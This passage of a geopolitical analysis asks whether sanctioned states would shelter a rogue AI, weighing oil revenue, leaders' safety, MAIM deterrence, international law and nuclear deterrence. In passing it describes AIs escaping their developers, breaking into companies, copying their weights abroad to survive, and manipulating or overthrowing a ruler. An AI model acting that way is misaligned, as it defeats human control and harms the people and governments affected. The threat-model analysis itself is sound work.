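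These attacks would continue whether or not Russia hosted a rogue AI, so the damage they already do would not be a consequence of hosting one. But Russia still benefits from some Ukrainian restraint, which it could lose. Ukraine paused its refinery strikes for two weeks in October, when Trump was calling for calm to bring down fuel prices before the midterm elections. If Russia sheltered an AI that was attacking American companies, Washington might stop asking Ukraine to hold back.

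### The Strait of Hormuz

The same war has made Russia richer and Iran poorer. Before it began, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Iran's attacks on ships there have made oil from elsewhere more valuable, including Russian oil, which reaches China and India without crossing the strait. British naval monitors counted 15 incidents in August, 18 in September and 25 in the first two weeks of October. CREA's *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) estimates that the crisis added €31 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue in six months.

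Iran's own crude has to get past a US naval blockade, which the United States suspended under the June memorandum and restored in mid-July. No new Iranian crude reached China in the following seven weeks, according to MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026). Claire Jungman of the tracking firm Vortexa said that some Iranian oil had got out every month even at the height of the sanctions in 2019 and 2020.

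For a while Iran could still sell oil from tankers already in Asia. It had about 70 million barrels in storage off Malaysia in January, but at most 3.8 million remained by 20 November, according to MarineLink's *Iranian Floating Crude Storage Drops to Under 4 Million Barrels* (2026). Another 20 tankers, nearly all visible on satellite images, lay empty off Sri Lanka. In October, China's total crude imports were about 2 million barrels a day below their pre-war level, roughly what Iran used to supply, Brooks points out. The tanker counts support his conclusion that the blockade is holding, though high prices could also explain part of the shortfall in China's imports. Some refined products still get through, according to Press TV's *Iran continues to export oil products despite US blockade* (2026), an Iranian state outlet's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

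Iran has almost no current crude income to lose by hosting a rogue AI, but it could lose the chance of getting that income back. Brooks expects American support for the blockade to fade after the midterm elections, and thinks Iran only has to hold out until the new Congress meets in January. If Iran's leaders agree, they may believe they are weeks away from recovering tens of billions of dollars a year. Sheltering a rogue AI would give Washington a new reason to continue the blockade.

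### A year of lost sales

Russia has much more current income at stake. It exported $21.1 billion of oil in October, or about $253 billion a year at that rate. India received 2.05 million of the 6.8 million barrels a day that Russia exported, or about 30 per cent. The calculations below assume that volumes and world prices stay at October's level all year and that India pays the average price.

| Change | Calculation | Annual loss |
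|---|---|---|
| Indian buyers stop and nobody else takes the oil | 30% × $253 billion | $76 billion |
| Indian buyers stop and Russia resells it all for $10 less | 2.05 million × 365 × $10 | $7.5 billion |
| The discount on all Russian oil rises by $10 | 6.8 million × 365 × $10 | $25 billion |

CREA's figures lead to a similar estimate for the worst case. India spent €5.8 billion on Russian crude in October, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). Losing a year of sales at that level would cost Russia about €70 billion, or $79 billion at $1.13 to the euro. At November's lower volume of 1.65 million barrels a day, the loss would be about $61 billion.

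The Russian government would lose less than the exporters. In October its net income from oil taxes was around $10 billion, a little under half of export revenue. If that ratio held, a $10 increase in the per-barrel discount would cost the government about $12 billion a year, and losing all sales to India would cost it about $36 billion. These estimates are rough, because Russia also taxes oil used at home and would save on subsidies if fuel prices fell.

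These numbers can be checked against what happened in the autumn of 2025. *Russian oil export revenues reached the lowest level* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russia's monthly oil revenue fell by about $1.9 billion in November, to a wartime low of $11 billion, when India's imports of Russian oil dropped by 40 per cent. Over a year, the loss would be about $23 billion, close to the effect of a $10 discount. World oil prices were also weak, so the sanctions did not cause the whole fall.

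Given these sums, stolen money looks like a poor reason for Russia to host a rogue AI. The $1.5 billion that hackers took from Bybit, the largest single theft attributed to North Korea, is worth about two days of Russian oil exports. If discovery would cost Russia $25 billion in oil revenue, a 6 per cent chance of that loss would cancel out the gain from a theft of Bybit's size every year. An AI would have to offer Russia something its oil money can't buy, such as a decisive military advantage.

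### Why a complete cut is unlikely

Sanctions lowered the price Russia received for its oil for longer than they kept that oil off the market. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) found that after the slump of November 2025, Russia's seaborne exports rose by 15 per cent in December, and revenue recovered slightly to $11.4 billion even though prices fell further. By then, 621 oil tankers were under sanctions from at least one government.

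China could now take much of the oil India gave up. Its imports are short by 2 million barrels a day, almost exactly what India bought from Russia in October. Russia would need more ships to send more oil from the Baltic and Black Sea to China, and Beijing could demand a larger discount once it was nearly the only customer. Russia would still lose far less than $76 billion, but it would be more vulnerable if China objected to the AI.

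China and India's need for oil also restrains the governments that would have to threaten them. Taking nearly 7 million barrels a day off a market already short of Gulf oil would raise fuel prices everywhere, including in the United States. Russia's revenue could even rise, if half its exports stopped and the price it received for the rest more than doubled. The United States has already relaxed its own sanctions to avoid a shortage, while the invasion of Ukraine was still under way, so Russia would have good reason to doubt that Washington would stop the trade over a rogue AI.

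That doubt would weaken if Gulf supplies kept recovering. Kpler expects India to buy only about 1.5 million barrels of Russian crude a day in December and early 2027. The more Russian crude Indian refiners replace with Saudi or Iraqi oil, the easier it becomes for them to give up the rest and for Washington to insist that they do.

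## The personal safety of leaders

The leader who decides whether to host a rogue AI personally suffers few of the losses described so far. If Indian refiners stopped buying Russian oil, Russia would lose billions of dollars, but Vladimir Putin would live as comfortably as before. Ordinary Iranians pay the rising food prices, and North Korean labourers in Russia hand over most of their wages. The UN has banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea since 2006, yet Kim Jong Un still rides in imported limousines.

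Sanctions can endanger a ruler indirectly, by leaving him less money for the soldiers and officials who keep him in power. The political scientist Nikolay Marinov found in 2005 that leaders under economic sanctions were more likely to lose office. But arrest, exile and death fall on the ruler himself, so the threat of them might deter a ruler who doesn't much care what sanctions do to his country. In the decision rule, W is the loss from an attack, and it can be far larger for the ruler than for the state, as it would be if an air strike killed only him.

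### What happens to leaders who lose office

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, expanding a data set Goemans had built with Giacomo Chiozza. He recorded how each leader left office and what happened to them in the following year. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules, as when a leader retires or loses an election. Irregular exits break those rules and nearly always involve force, as in a coup, a revolt or an invasion.

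Of the leaders who left office by regular means, 92 per cent came to no harm, compared with only 20 per cent of those removed irregularly. Of the latter, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent were killed. The difference makes sense, because someone who has seized power by force has good reason to stop his predecessor from doing the same.

Goemans then estimated how wars and international crises affected the risk of each kind of exit. Defeat made irregular removal more likely but had no clear effect on regular removal. Victory helped leaders surprisingly little, and Chiozza and Goemans had already found in 2004 that it did not significantly lengthen their time in office. If the pattern holds for a war over a rogue AI, a ruler who fought one would risk prison or death for a fairly small political reward.

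Foreign governments directly deposed 43 leaders in 85 years, fewer than one in ten of those removed irregularly. People in their own countries removed most of the others. A dictator therefore has more reason to fear his generals than foreign commandos, and he might value an AI that could uncover a coup plot more than one that could shoot down missiles.

How a leader would fall from power also affects how he bargains. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) presents a model in which leaders make more concessions to avoid a war if its outcome has little effect on their hold on power, and if losing power would do them little other harm. An elected president who gives way in a dispute may lose the next election but can usually retire safely. A dictator will hold out for better terms, because giving way may make him look weak to the officers around him, who could overthrow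 and kill him. The model correctly predicted which kinds of non-democratic government were more often involved in wars.

None of the three rulers can count on a safe retirement. Kim and Mojtaba Khamenei hold their positions for life. A 2020 law gives former Russian presidents immunity from prosecution, but Putin's successor could repeal it. Putin has also been under an International Criminal Court (ICC) arrest warrant since March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children.

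For a ruler in this position, giving up an AI that he thinks keeps him in power could be as dangerous as losing a war. His response depends on how secure he feels. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who already expect to be overthrown are especially likely to start conflicts, a form of gambling for resurrection. Goemans gives the example of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, who sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 to pursue mutineers from his own army. Tanzania drove Amin's troops out and invaded Uganda, and Amin fled into exile the next year.

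A secure dictator has reason to avoid war, since losing one is among the few things that could bring him down. So threats over a rogue AI should work better on a ruler with firm control of his army than on one who expects a coup. But the research is about wars, and nobody knows whether rulers would think the same way about sheltering an AI.

### Maduro, Khamenei, Saddam and Gaddafi

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. They flew him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to New York, where he was soon in a Brooklyn jail (ABC7 New York, *Venezuela's Maduro now in jail in NYC*, 2026). Two days later he told a Manhattan court that he was innocent and "still president" (ABC News, *Maduro declares 'I am innocent' and 'still president' in Manhattan court appearance*, 2026). The couple are due to stand trial on drug and firearms charges on 1 June 2027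 (Deese, *Ex-Venezuelan dictator Nicolas Maduro and wife scheduled for June 2027 trial*, 2026). In October 2026 prosecutors added allegations of torture against Maduro (PBS News, *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture*, 2026).

Maduro stayed in power after Washington imposed sanctions on Venezuela's state oil company in 2019 and charged him with drug trafficking in 2020. The raid removed him in one night, but his government stayed in place, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. Deputies elsewhere will have noticed that she gained from his capture. If a ruler became a target for sheltering an AI, the people around him might prefer to hand over either the AI or the ruler.

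A strike killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, in the first hour of the war on Iran. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that it hit a meeting of senior officials in Tehran and that his daughter, his daughter-in-law and at least one grandchild also died. i24NEWS's *Araghchi recounts Israeli and US strike that killed former Supreme Leader* (2026) carries a later account by Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, who described three explosions and an escape through the rubble.

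Further strikes killed much of Iran's political and military elite, including the security chief, Ali Larijani. President Trump said in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change", but Iran quickly replaced the dead and kept fighting. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was reportedly injured and had not appeared in public by mid-June.

Two earlier rulers lost their governments as well as their lives. An American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein of Iraq in April 2003. American soldiers found him that December, and the new Iraqi government hanged him three years later. Libyan rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011 after months of NATO air strikes had helped them win a civil war. He had given up his nuclear programme in 2003. None of the four had nuclear weapons, whereas Kim and Putin do.

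### How Pyongyang and Moscow reacted

North Korea's foreign ministry condemned the capture of Maduro within a day, calling it "the most serious form of encroachment on sovereignty". *North Korea's Initial Reaction to US Operations in Venezuela* (2026), published by 38 North, an American website that analyses North Korea, points out that the 191-word statement referred only to "the present Venezuelan situation" and did not mention a raid or an attack. The statement's language was still angrier than the ministry's response to the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

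The ministry issued the statement only to foreign audiences. North Korea's main domestic newspapers had covered US-Venezuelan tension almost daily since mid-December but had not reported the capture as of 6 January. After that first statement, Pyongyang stopped commenting on Venezuela, according to 38 North's *North Korea Silent on Venezuela After Initial Reaction* (2026). A government that presents its ruler as untouchable has reason not to tell its people that foreign soldiers can seize a president in his own capital. Arab News' *North Korea denounces US capture of Maduro as ‘serious encroachment of sovereignty’* (2026) calls the raid a "nightmare scenario" for North Korea's leadership.

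Kim Jong Un watched a test of hypersonic missiles the day after the US captured Maduro. The missiles hit targets 1,000 kilometres away, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kim Jong Un Tests Hypersonic Missiles After US Seizes Maduro* (2026). Kim said "the recent geopolitical crisis" showed why his country needed a nuclear deterrent. He may have meant Venezuela, but he didn't name it, and the launch came so soon after the raid that his officers had probably planned it earlier.

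On 23 March, less than four weeks after Khamenei's death, North Korea's parliament amended the constitution to strengthen Kim's authority over its nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). The timing suggests a connection, but the same revision dropped the goal of reunification with South Korea, a change Kim had been preparing since 2023. In late November he went further and said he would treat any challenge to the country's nuclear status as an open declaration of war, according to the Russian state media report *Ким Чен Ын приравнял посягательство на ядерный статус КНДР к объявлению войны* (Алешин, 2026). North Korea had held the same policy for years before 2026, so the two cases at most reinforced a view Kim already held.

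Moscow called the capture of Maduro an "act of armed aggression". Within days it had declared its support for Rodríguez and urged Washington to de-escalate, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia pledges support for interim Venezuelan president* (2026). Putin had signed a partnership treaty with Maduro eight months before, though it did not commit Russia to defend him. Russia kept its relationship with the Venezuelan government but did not fight for Maduro. Any ruler who relies on Russia or China for his personal safety could conclude that they might not fight for him either.

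In December 2011 Putin complained on Russian television that the world had watched Gaddafi die covered in blood, and he accused the United States of striking Gaddafi's convoy with drones before the rebels caught him.

### Threats and assurances

The threat of death or capture will persuade a ruler to refuse an AI only if he expects to be safer without it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling called the promise not to shoot, which is often unspoken, an assurance.

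Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. A very strong state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make another demand or attack after the target has complied. To make its assurances believable, it needs a reputation for leaving alone those who comply.

Cebul and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to some islands administered by Japan. They varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint after an earlier dispute. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing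 to accept China's demand when they believed both its threats and its assurances. American survey respondents are a poor stand-in for dictators, but the researchers expect policymakers to respond in the same direction, partly because policymakers are more used to thinking about an opponent's next move.

Saddam and Gaddafi are better evidence. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) uses captured Iraqi recordings to study how Saddam saw his choices in the 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programmes but had not fully disclosed them, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose sanctions without them.

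Gaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would disarm him and then attack. Pauly found that the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam made Gaddafi ask for more assurances rather than simply give in. He eventually got them, but eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the Libyan bargain had been a trick to disarm the country before invading it, and the next ruler offered such assurances will know what happened to Gaddafi.

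An example with invented figures shows how a display of force can weaken a threat. Suppose a ruler thinks other governments have an even chance of discovering the AI. He also expects the AI to protect him from plots at home, which would lower his overall chance of being killed or captured by 6 percentage points.

| Ruler's belief | Risk if he refuses the AI | Risk if he hosts it and others find out | Overall risk if he hosts | Safer choice |
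|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies mostly leave compliant rulers alone | 10% | 30% | 14% | Refuse |
| Enemies attack rulers whether or not they comply | 40% | 50% | 39% | Host |

In the first row, his risk without the AI's protection would be 20 per cent, halfway between 10 and 30. The protection lowers it to 14 per cent, which is still worse than the 10 per cent he faces if he refuses. In the second row, discovery is more dangerous than in the first row, but refusing is much more dangerous too. The halfway point is 45 per cent and the protection lowers it to 39. He is then slightly safer with the AI than without it, so his enemies' threat, though more frightening, is less effective at deterring him from hosting it.

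Pauly describes three reasons why rulers doubt assurances, and all of them would apply to a demand to shut down a rogue AI. One is that the enemy making the demand usually wants other things too. Iran could shut down an AI and still face attack over its nuclear programme, unless Washington clearly separated the two demands.

Rulers also have more than one enemy, and a promise from one doesn't bind the others. An American promise to spare Mojtaba Khamenei would do little to protect him if Israel meant to kill him. Similarly, the leaked 28-point peace plan offered everyone involved in the war in Ukraine a full amnesty, but the United States and Russia can't cancel the ICC's warrant for Putin by agreeing between themselves.

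The remaining fear is that a concession will reveal something new and invite further demands. Pauly found that Britain and the United States reduced this fear in Libya by privately showing Gaddafi how much they already knew. They could do the same with a leader hosting a rogue AI, for example by naming the building where the AI was running. He would then give away less by admitting it was there. But he could still have hidden a copy of the weights, so even a government that meant to leave him alone might go on threatening him.

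### Two lessons a ruler could draw

The captures and killings of 2026 can be read as a warning to potential hosts. American and Israeli intelligence located two well-guarded rulers in their own capitals, one of them in a meeting with his closest officials. A ruler who knows this has less reason to believe that he could keep an AI secret or survive its discovery. Secrecy is harder still because a large data centre involves many people who might talk, including engineers and suppliers of electricity and spare parts. His security chiefs have reason to worry too, since the strikes on Iran killed many people of their rank.

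A leader could equally conclude that he needs more protection. Neither Maduro nor Khamenei was sheltering a rogue AI, so refusing one does not guarantee safety. Negotiating does not guarantee it either, since Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before Iranian and American officials were due to hold another round of talks. A frightened leader might want an AI that could find informers among his bodyguards, detect intrusions into his phones or notice a general moving troops without orders. It might make him harder for his enemies to find, though it could not stop a bomb once they had found him.

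The first lesson applies least to Kim and Putin, because their enemies would have to consider nuclear retaliation before trying to kill them. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Kim and Putin also have less need for an AI to protect them from foreigners. If an AI appealed to them personally, it would be mainly because it could help them against rivals at home.

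Mojtaba Khamenei has no such deterrent, and his enemies have already killed his father. They can reach Iran's leaders, so they hardly need to make the threat more credible. He has much more reason to doubt that giving up an AI would save him. Of the three, he is the most likely to draw the second lesson. An assurance that covered Israel as well as the United States would probably do more to change his mind than another threat.

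### The AI as a rival to the ruler

The ruler might also have to fear the AI itself. To protect him from plots, it would need access to surveillance, official communications or the money that pays his soldiers, and with any of these it could help overthrow him. It could hide a real conspiracy, invent a false one to make him purge loyal officers, or offer a rival general the presidency in return for more computers. Dictators commonly guard against betrayal by having several security services watch one another, and a ruler who let one AI run them all would lose that safeguard. He could confine the AI to isolated machines and use it only to design weapons, but then it could do little to protect him from a coup. In the decision rule, the access that increases B, the gain from hosting, also increases A, the harm the AI might do. No AI has overthrown a government, so a ruler would have to guess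 at the risk. But he knows from the history of coups that the people best placed to remove a dictator are usually the ones who protect him.

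## Military strikes on a state that hosts a rogue AI

The risk of a military attack is the largest loss in the decision rule's invented example, making up 5 of the 10.5 total that leads the state to refuse. A real government would have to estimate that risk itself, by considering whether its enemies would treat hosting as a grave threat, whether the law would restrain them, and what they have done to similar states before.

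### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that governments would attack one another over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, it might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not trust that state to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded.

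The sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes as the last resort. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney includes both data centres and their power supplies among the likely targets. If every government expects its project to be sabotaged, none has much reason to race for dominance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping an AI project in advance. Its name echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that relies instead on each side being able to retaliate and destroy the other after being attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

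Hendrycks and his co-authors were writing about bids for dominance, so applying MAIM to a host extends their argument. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also concerns such bids. It examines whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or deny them to rivals. A host may have no such ambition. But Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if AIs were designing their successors with little human oversight, even a country's allies would have reason to fear that the country would lose control of the AIs. That reasoning applies easily to an AI that nobody controls.

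A state hosting a rogue AI is less able to comply with a threat of military strikes than a government that runs its own AI project and can stop it. The host can cut the power to the machines it knows about, but it can't recall copies the AI has made elsewhere.

### Objections to MAIM

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that MAIM lacks some of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable, including confidence about who carried out an attack. They also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since China is probably only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI able to do its own research could turn a short lead into a huge one, and that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows who was responsible.

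In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see each other's progress clearly enough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this is dangerous but say any race for superintelligence has this problem. They also point out that the data centres used to develop leading models are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground.

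A state hosting a rogue AI would be harder to watch than one developing a new model, because running a finished model takes much less hardware. The 1,111 Dell servers that Russia imported through India would draw roughly 11 megawatts, about as much as 9,000 American homes, and a government could plausibly fit them in a tunnel.

David Abecassis warns in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that AIs might improve themselves into a superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years. A rogue AI trying to survive could need much less time than either estimate. If its weights took up a terabyte, it could send a copy abroad over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

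The criticism that matters most for hosting comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They argue that a state that gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape attack. The same argument applies to a host threatened only with the loss of a data centre. Assume that such a strike would cost the host 5 out of 100 and is certain to follow discovery. If the other figures in the decision rule are unchanged, hosting has an expected cost of 8 and an expected gain of 10, so the state hosts. The strike would cut short the AI's benefits, but the state would have had none of them if it had refused to host.

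Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even when they don't stop a project, because the state must spend money protecting it and may avoid the most dangerous methods. For a host, that might mean keeping the AI off the internet. To make the host refuse the AI altogether, its enemies would probably have to threaten something it valued more than the computers, such as its air force or its hold on power, and that would mean threatening a much larger war.

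### What governments have said about force

No government appears to have announced that it would attack a state for sheltering a rogue AI. American politicians responded to the incidents of summer 2026 mainly by proposing to regulate developers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article from Rep. Lieu's office, treats the break-ins as closer to crime than to war, pointing out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony.

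*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring attacks on its AI industry a significant gap. It recommends detailed classified plans and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Its examples of responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The argument that heavily sanctioned states have nothing left to lose assumes that a host would face these same penalties.

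Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommends that American officials rehearse how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Stokes wants them to consider options that include strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking the centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

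MIRI cites an earlier proposal that members of an agreement to limit AI should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. A data centre that broke the agreement would be rogue in this sense even if its owners fully controlled every model in it.

A crisis exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 provides some evidence of how officials might react in private. It involved 50 people in total, 17 of them current or former US officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers and faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

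Before the players knew who was responsible for the attack, they said that if it was China, it would be an act of war that called for an assertive response. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both.

The exercise did not include a government protecting the AI. Such a government might look like an enemy for refusing to help, but it would be the only one able to switch the machines off without a fight. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten, which would leave the host as the only party worth threatening.

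### Self-defence and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but Russia could veto any resolution against itself or North Korea. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself and its allies "if an armed attack occurs". Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council at once.

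Whether a rogue AI had carried out an armed attack would depend on the harm it did. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of a bombing. An AI that crashed trains or shut down hospitals might meet that standard, but one that stole cryptocurrency almost certainly wouldn't.

Some governments also claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual standard comes from US secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid on an American steamboat in 1837 that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A hosted AI that had so far only earned money and designed engines would not meet that standard. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel said would one day produce material for bombs.

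The harm would also have to justify force against the host. States are normally responsible for the acts of groups they direct or control, and by definition nobody controls a rogue AI. But a government can become responsible for the acts of others by endorsing them. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran became responsible for the occupation once its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had approved it. Lawyers could argue that a government that shields an AI after an attack has endorsed the attack in much the same way.

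The United States and several allies use a different argument, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against an armed group on another state's territory if the host state won't or can't stop the group's attacks. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014, when it told the UN why it was bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

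Around a dozen states, mostly Western, have explicitly endorsed the doctrine. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, object that it does not appear in the Charter and lets powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed. They cite a 2004 opinion in which the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. Supporters reply that the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which a non-state group carried out.

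A host state would fit the "unwilling or unable" doctrine unusually well, because a government that had refused a request to shut down named machines would plainly be unwilling. Syria, by contrast, could say that it was fighting Islamic State. The doctrine would still require an actual or imminent armed attack, and nobody has tested it on an attacker that isn't a person or a group of people.

Hosting a rogue AI would probably be unlawful even if other states could not lawfully respond with force. In a 1949 case about mines that damaged British warships off Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Countermeasures against such a breach can include freezing assets or suspending treaties, but not bombing.

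Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotaging a bid for superintelligence as self-defence, but their argument is about strategy and how norms may change. Norms do sometimes weaken. Five days after the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Many international lawyers rejected this because Iran had no nuclear weapon to attack anyone with. The United States attacked Iran again eight months later, so a potential host would be unwise to rely on the law for protection.

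### The two attacks on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex near Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. The war that began on 28 February 2026 had much broader aims.

| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
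|---|---|---|
| Declared aims | Stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Israel also wanted to damage its missile force. | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. President Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government. |
| Main targets | Nuclear sites, air defences, missile launchers, commanders and scientists | Political and military leaders, missile forces and the navy |
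| Damage | The Pentagon estimated that it had set the nuclear programme back by one to two years. | The strikes killed Ali Khamenei and much of the leadership. A later blockade stopped crude exports. |
| What survived | The government, many missiles and probably most of the enriched uranium | The government under a new leader, and enough weapons to go on attacking ships in October |

Before the 2025 attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The United States destroyed or damaged large, fixed installations at well-known locations, but afterwards neither it nor inspectors could establish where all of the uranium was. A hidden copy of a model's weights would be even harder to find.

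The attacks also show that the United States will bomb a heavily sanctioned state over something that state might do later. A potential host without nuclear weapons has to take that seriously. But the United States had opposed Iran's nuclear programme for more than 20 years before 2025, and Israel regarded it as a threat to its existence. It is uncertain whether either country would react as strongly to a much newer danger such as a rogue AI.

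### Nuclear weapons as protection for a host

The United States has not bombed North Korea's nuclear sites or missile factories, even though North Korea has built and tested nuclear weapons, which Iran had not done. It also has not attacked Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, although it has armed Ukraine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, including roughly 1,700 that were deployed, and that North Korea had around 50, with enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

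*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before a first strike on a nuclear state is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

A strike succeeds if it destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used. Suppose a strike costs the attacker 1 unit to carry out, and retaliation after a failed strike does 100 units of damage. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success, success must bring a gain of about 12 units to justify the strike. At 50 per cent the gain must be 102, and at 10 per cent it must be 910. Russia has so many warheads, some of them on submarines, that the chance of a successful strike against it is close to zero.

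A strike on a data centre would leave the host's nuclear weapons intact, but the host might choose not to use them over one building. With the same I and D, if destroying the AI was worth 10 to the attacker, a strike would make sense only if the chance of nuclear retaliation was below 9 per cent. If the AI was more dangerous and destroying it was worth 50, the threshold would be 49 per cent. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a host less well the more its enemies fear the AI.

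Countries have carried out limited attacks on nuclear states. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed sites in Pakistan that it said militant groups were using. Pakistan denied involvement in the killings. It has about 170 nuclear warheads, but the two countries fought only with conventional weapons and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Ukraine has bombed Russia for years, and in June 2025 it damaged some of the bombers that can carry Russia's nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike either.

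India and Ukraine each bombed a nuclear-armed country that they blamed for earlier attacks on them, but neither was trying to overthrow its government. A potential host with nuclear weapons might conclude that hosting a rogue AI could lead to missile strikes on a data centre but not to an invasion. If W means the destruction of the regime, the host's r may therefore be below 0.09, the value at which the state in the invented example was indifferent.

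The comparison with Iran may overstate how much nuclear weapons protect a state from attack. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's main reactor complex. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. North Korea already had thousands of guns within range of Seoul and its suburbs, so it could deter an attack without a nuclear weapon. A strike on North Korea over a rogue AI would also put Seoul at risk.

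### What a state already under attack can still lose

Iran's enemies have already attacked it twice, so its leaders may think another attack is coming whatever they do. In that case r, the added risk of attack from hosting the AI, would be small for Iran. It may also be small for North Korea, because an attack there is unlikely with or without the AI.

Hosting a rogue AI could make an attack more severe even if it didn't make one more likely. Suppose a government puts the chance of another attack at 60 per cent whether or not it hosts, so r is zero. It would lose 20 in a limited campaign and 100 in a war to remove the government. It expects one attack in ten to be a war of removal, or three in ten if the AI is discovered. Discovery would therefore add 0.6 × 0.2 × 80, or 9.6, to its expected loss, and an even chance of discovery reduces that to 4.8. Adding the 5.5 that it expects to lose from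 sanctions, trade and the AI itself brings the total to 10.3, just over the gain of 10, so the government refuses to host.

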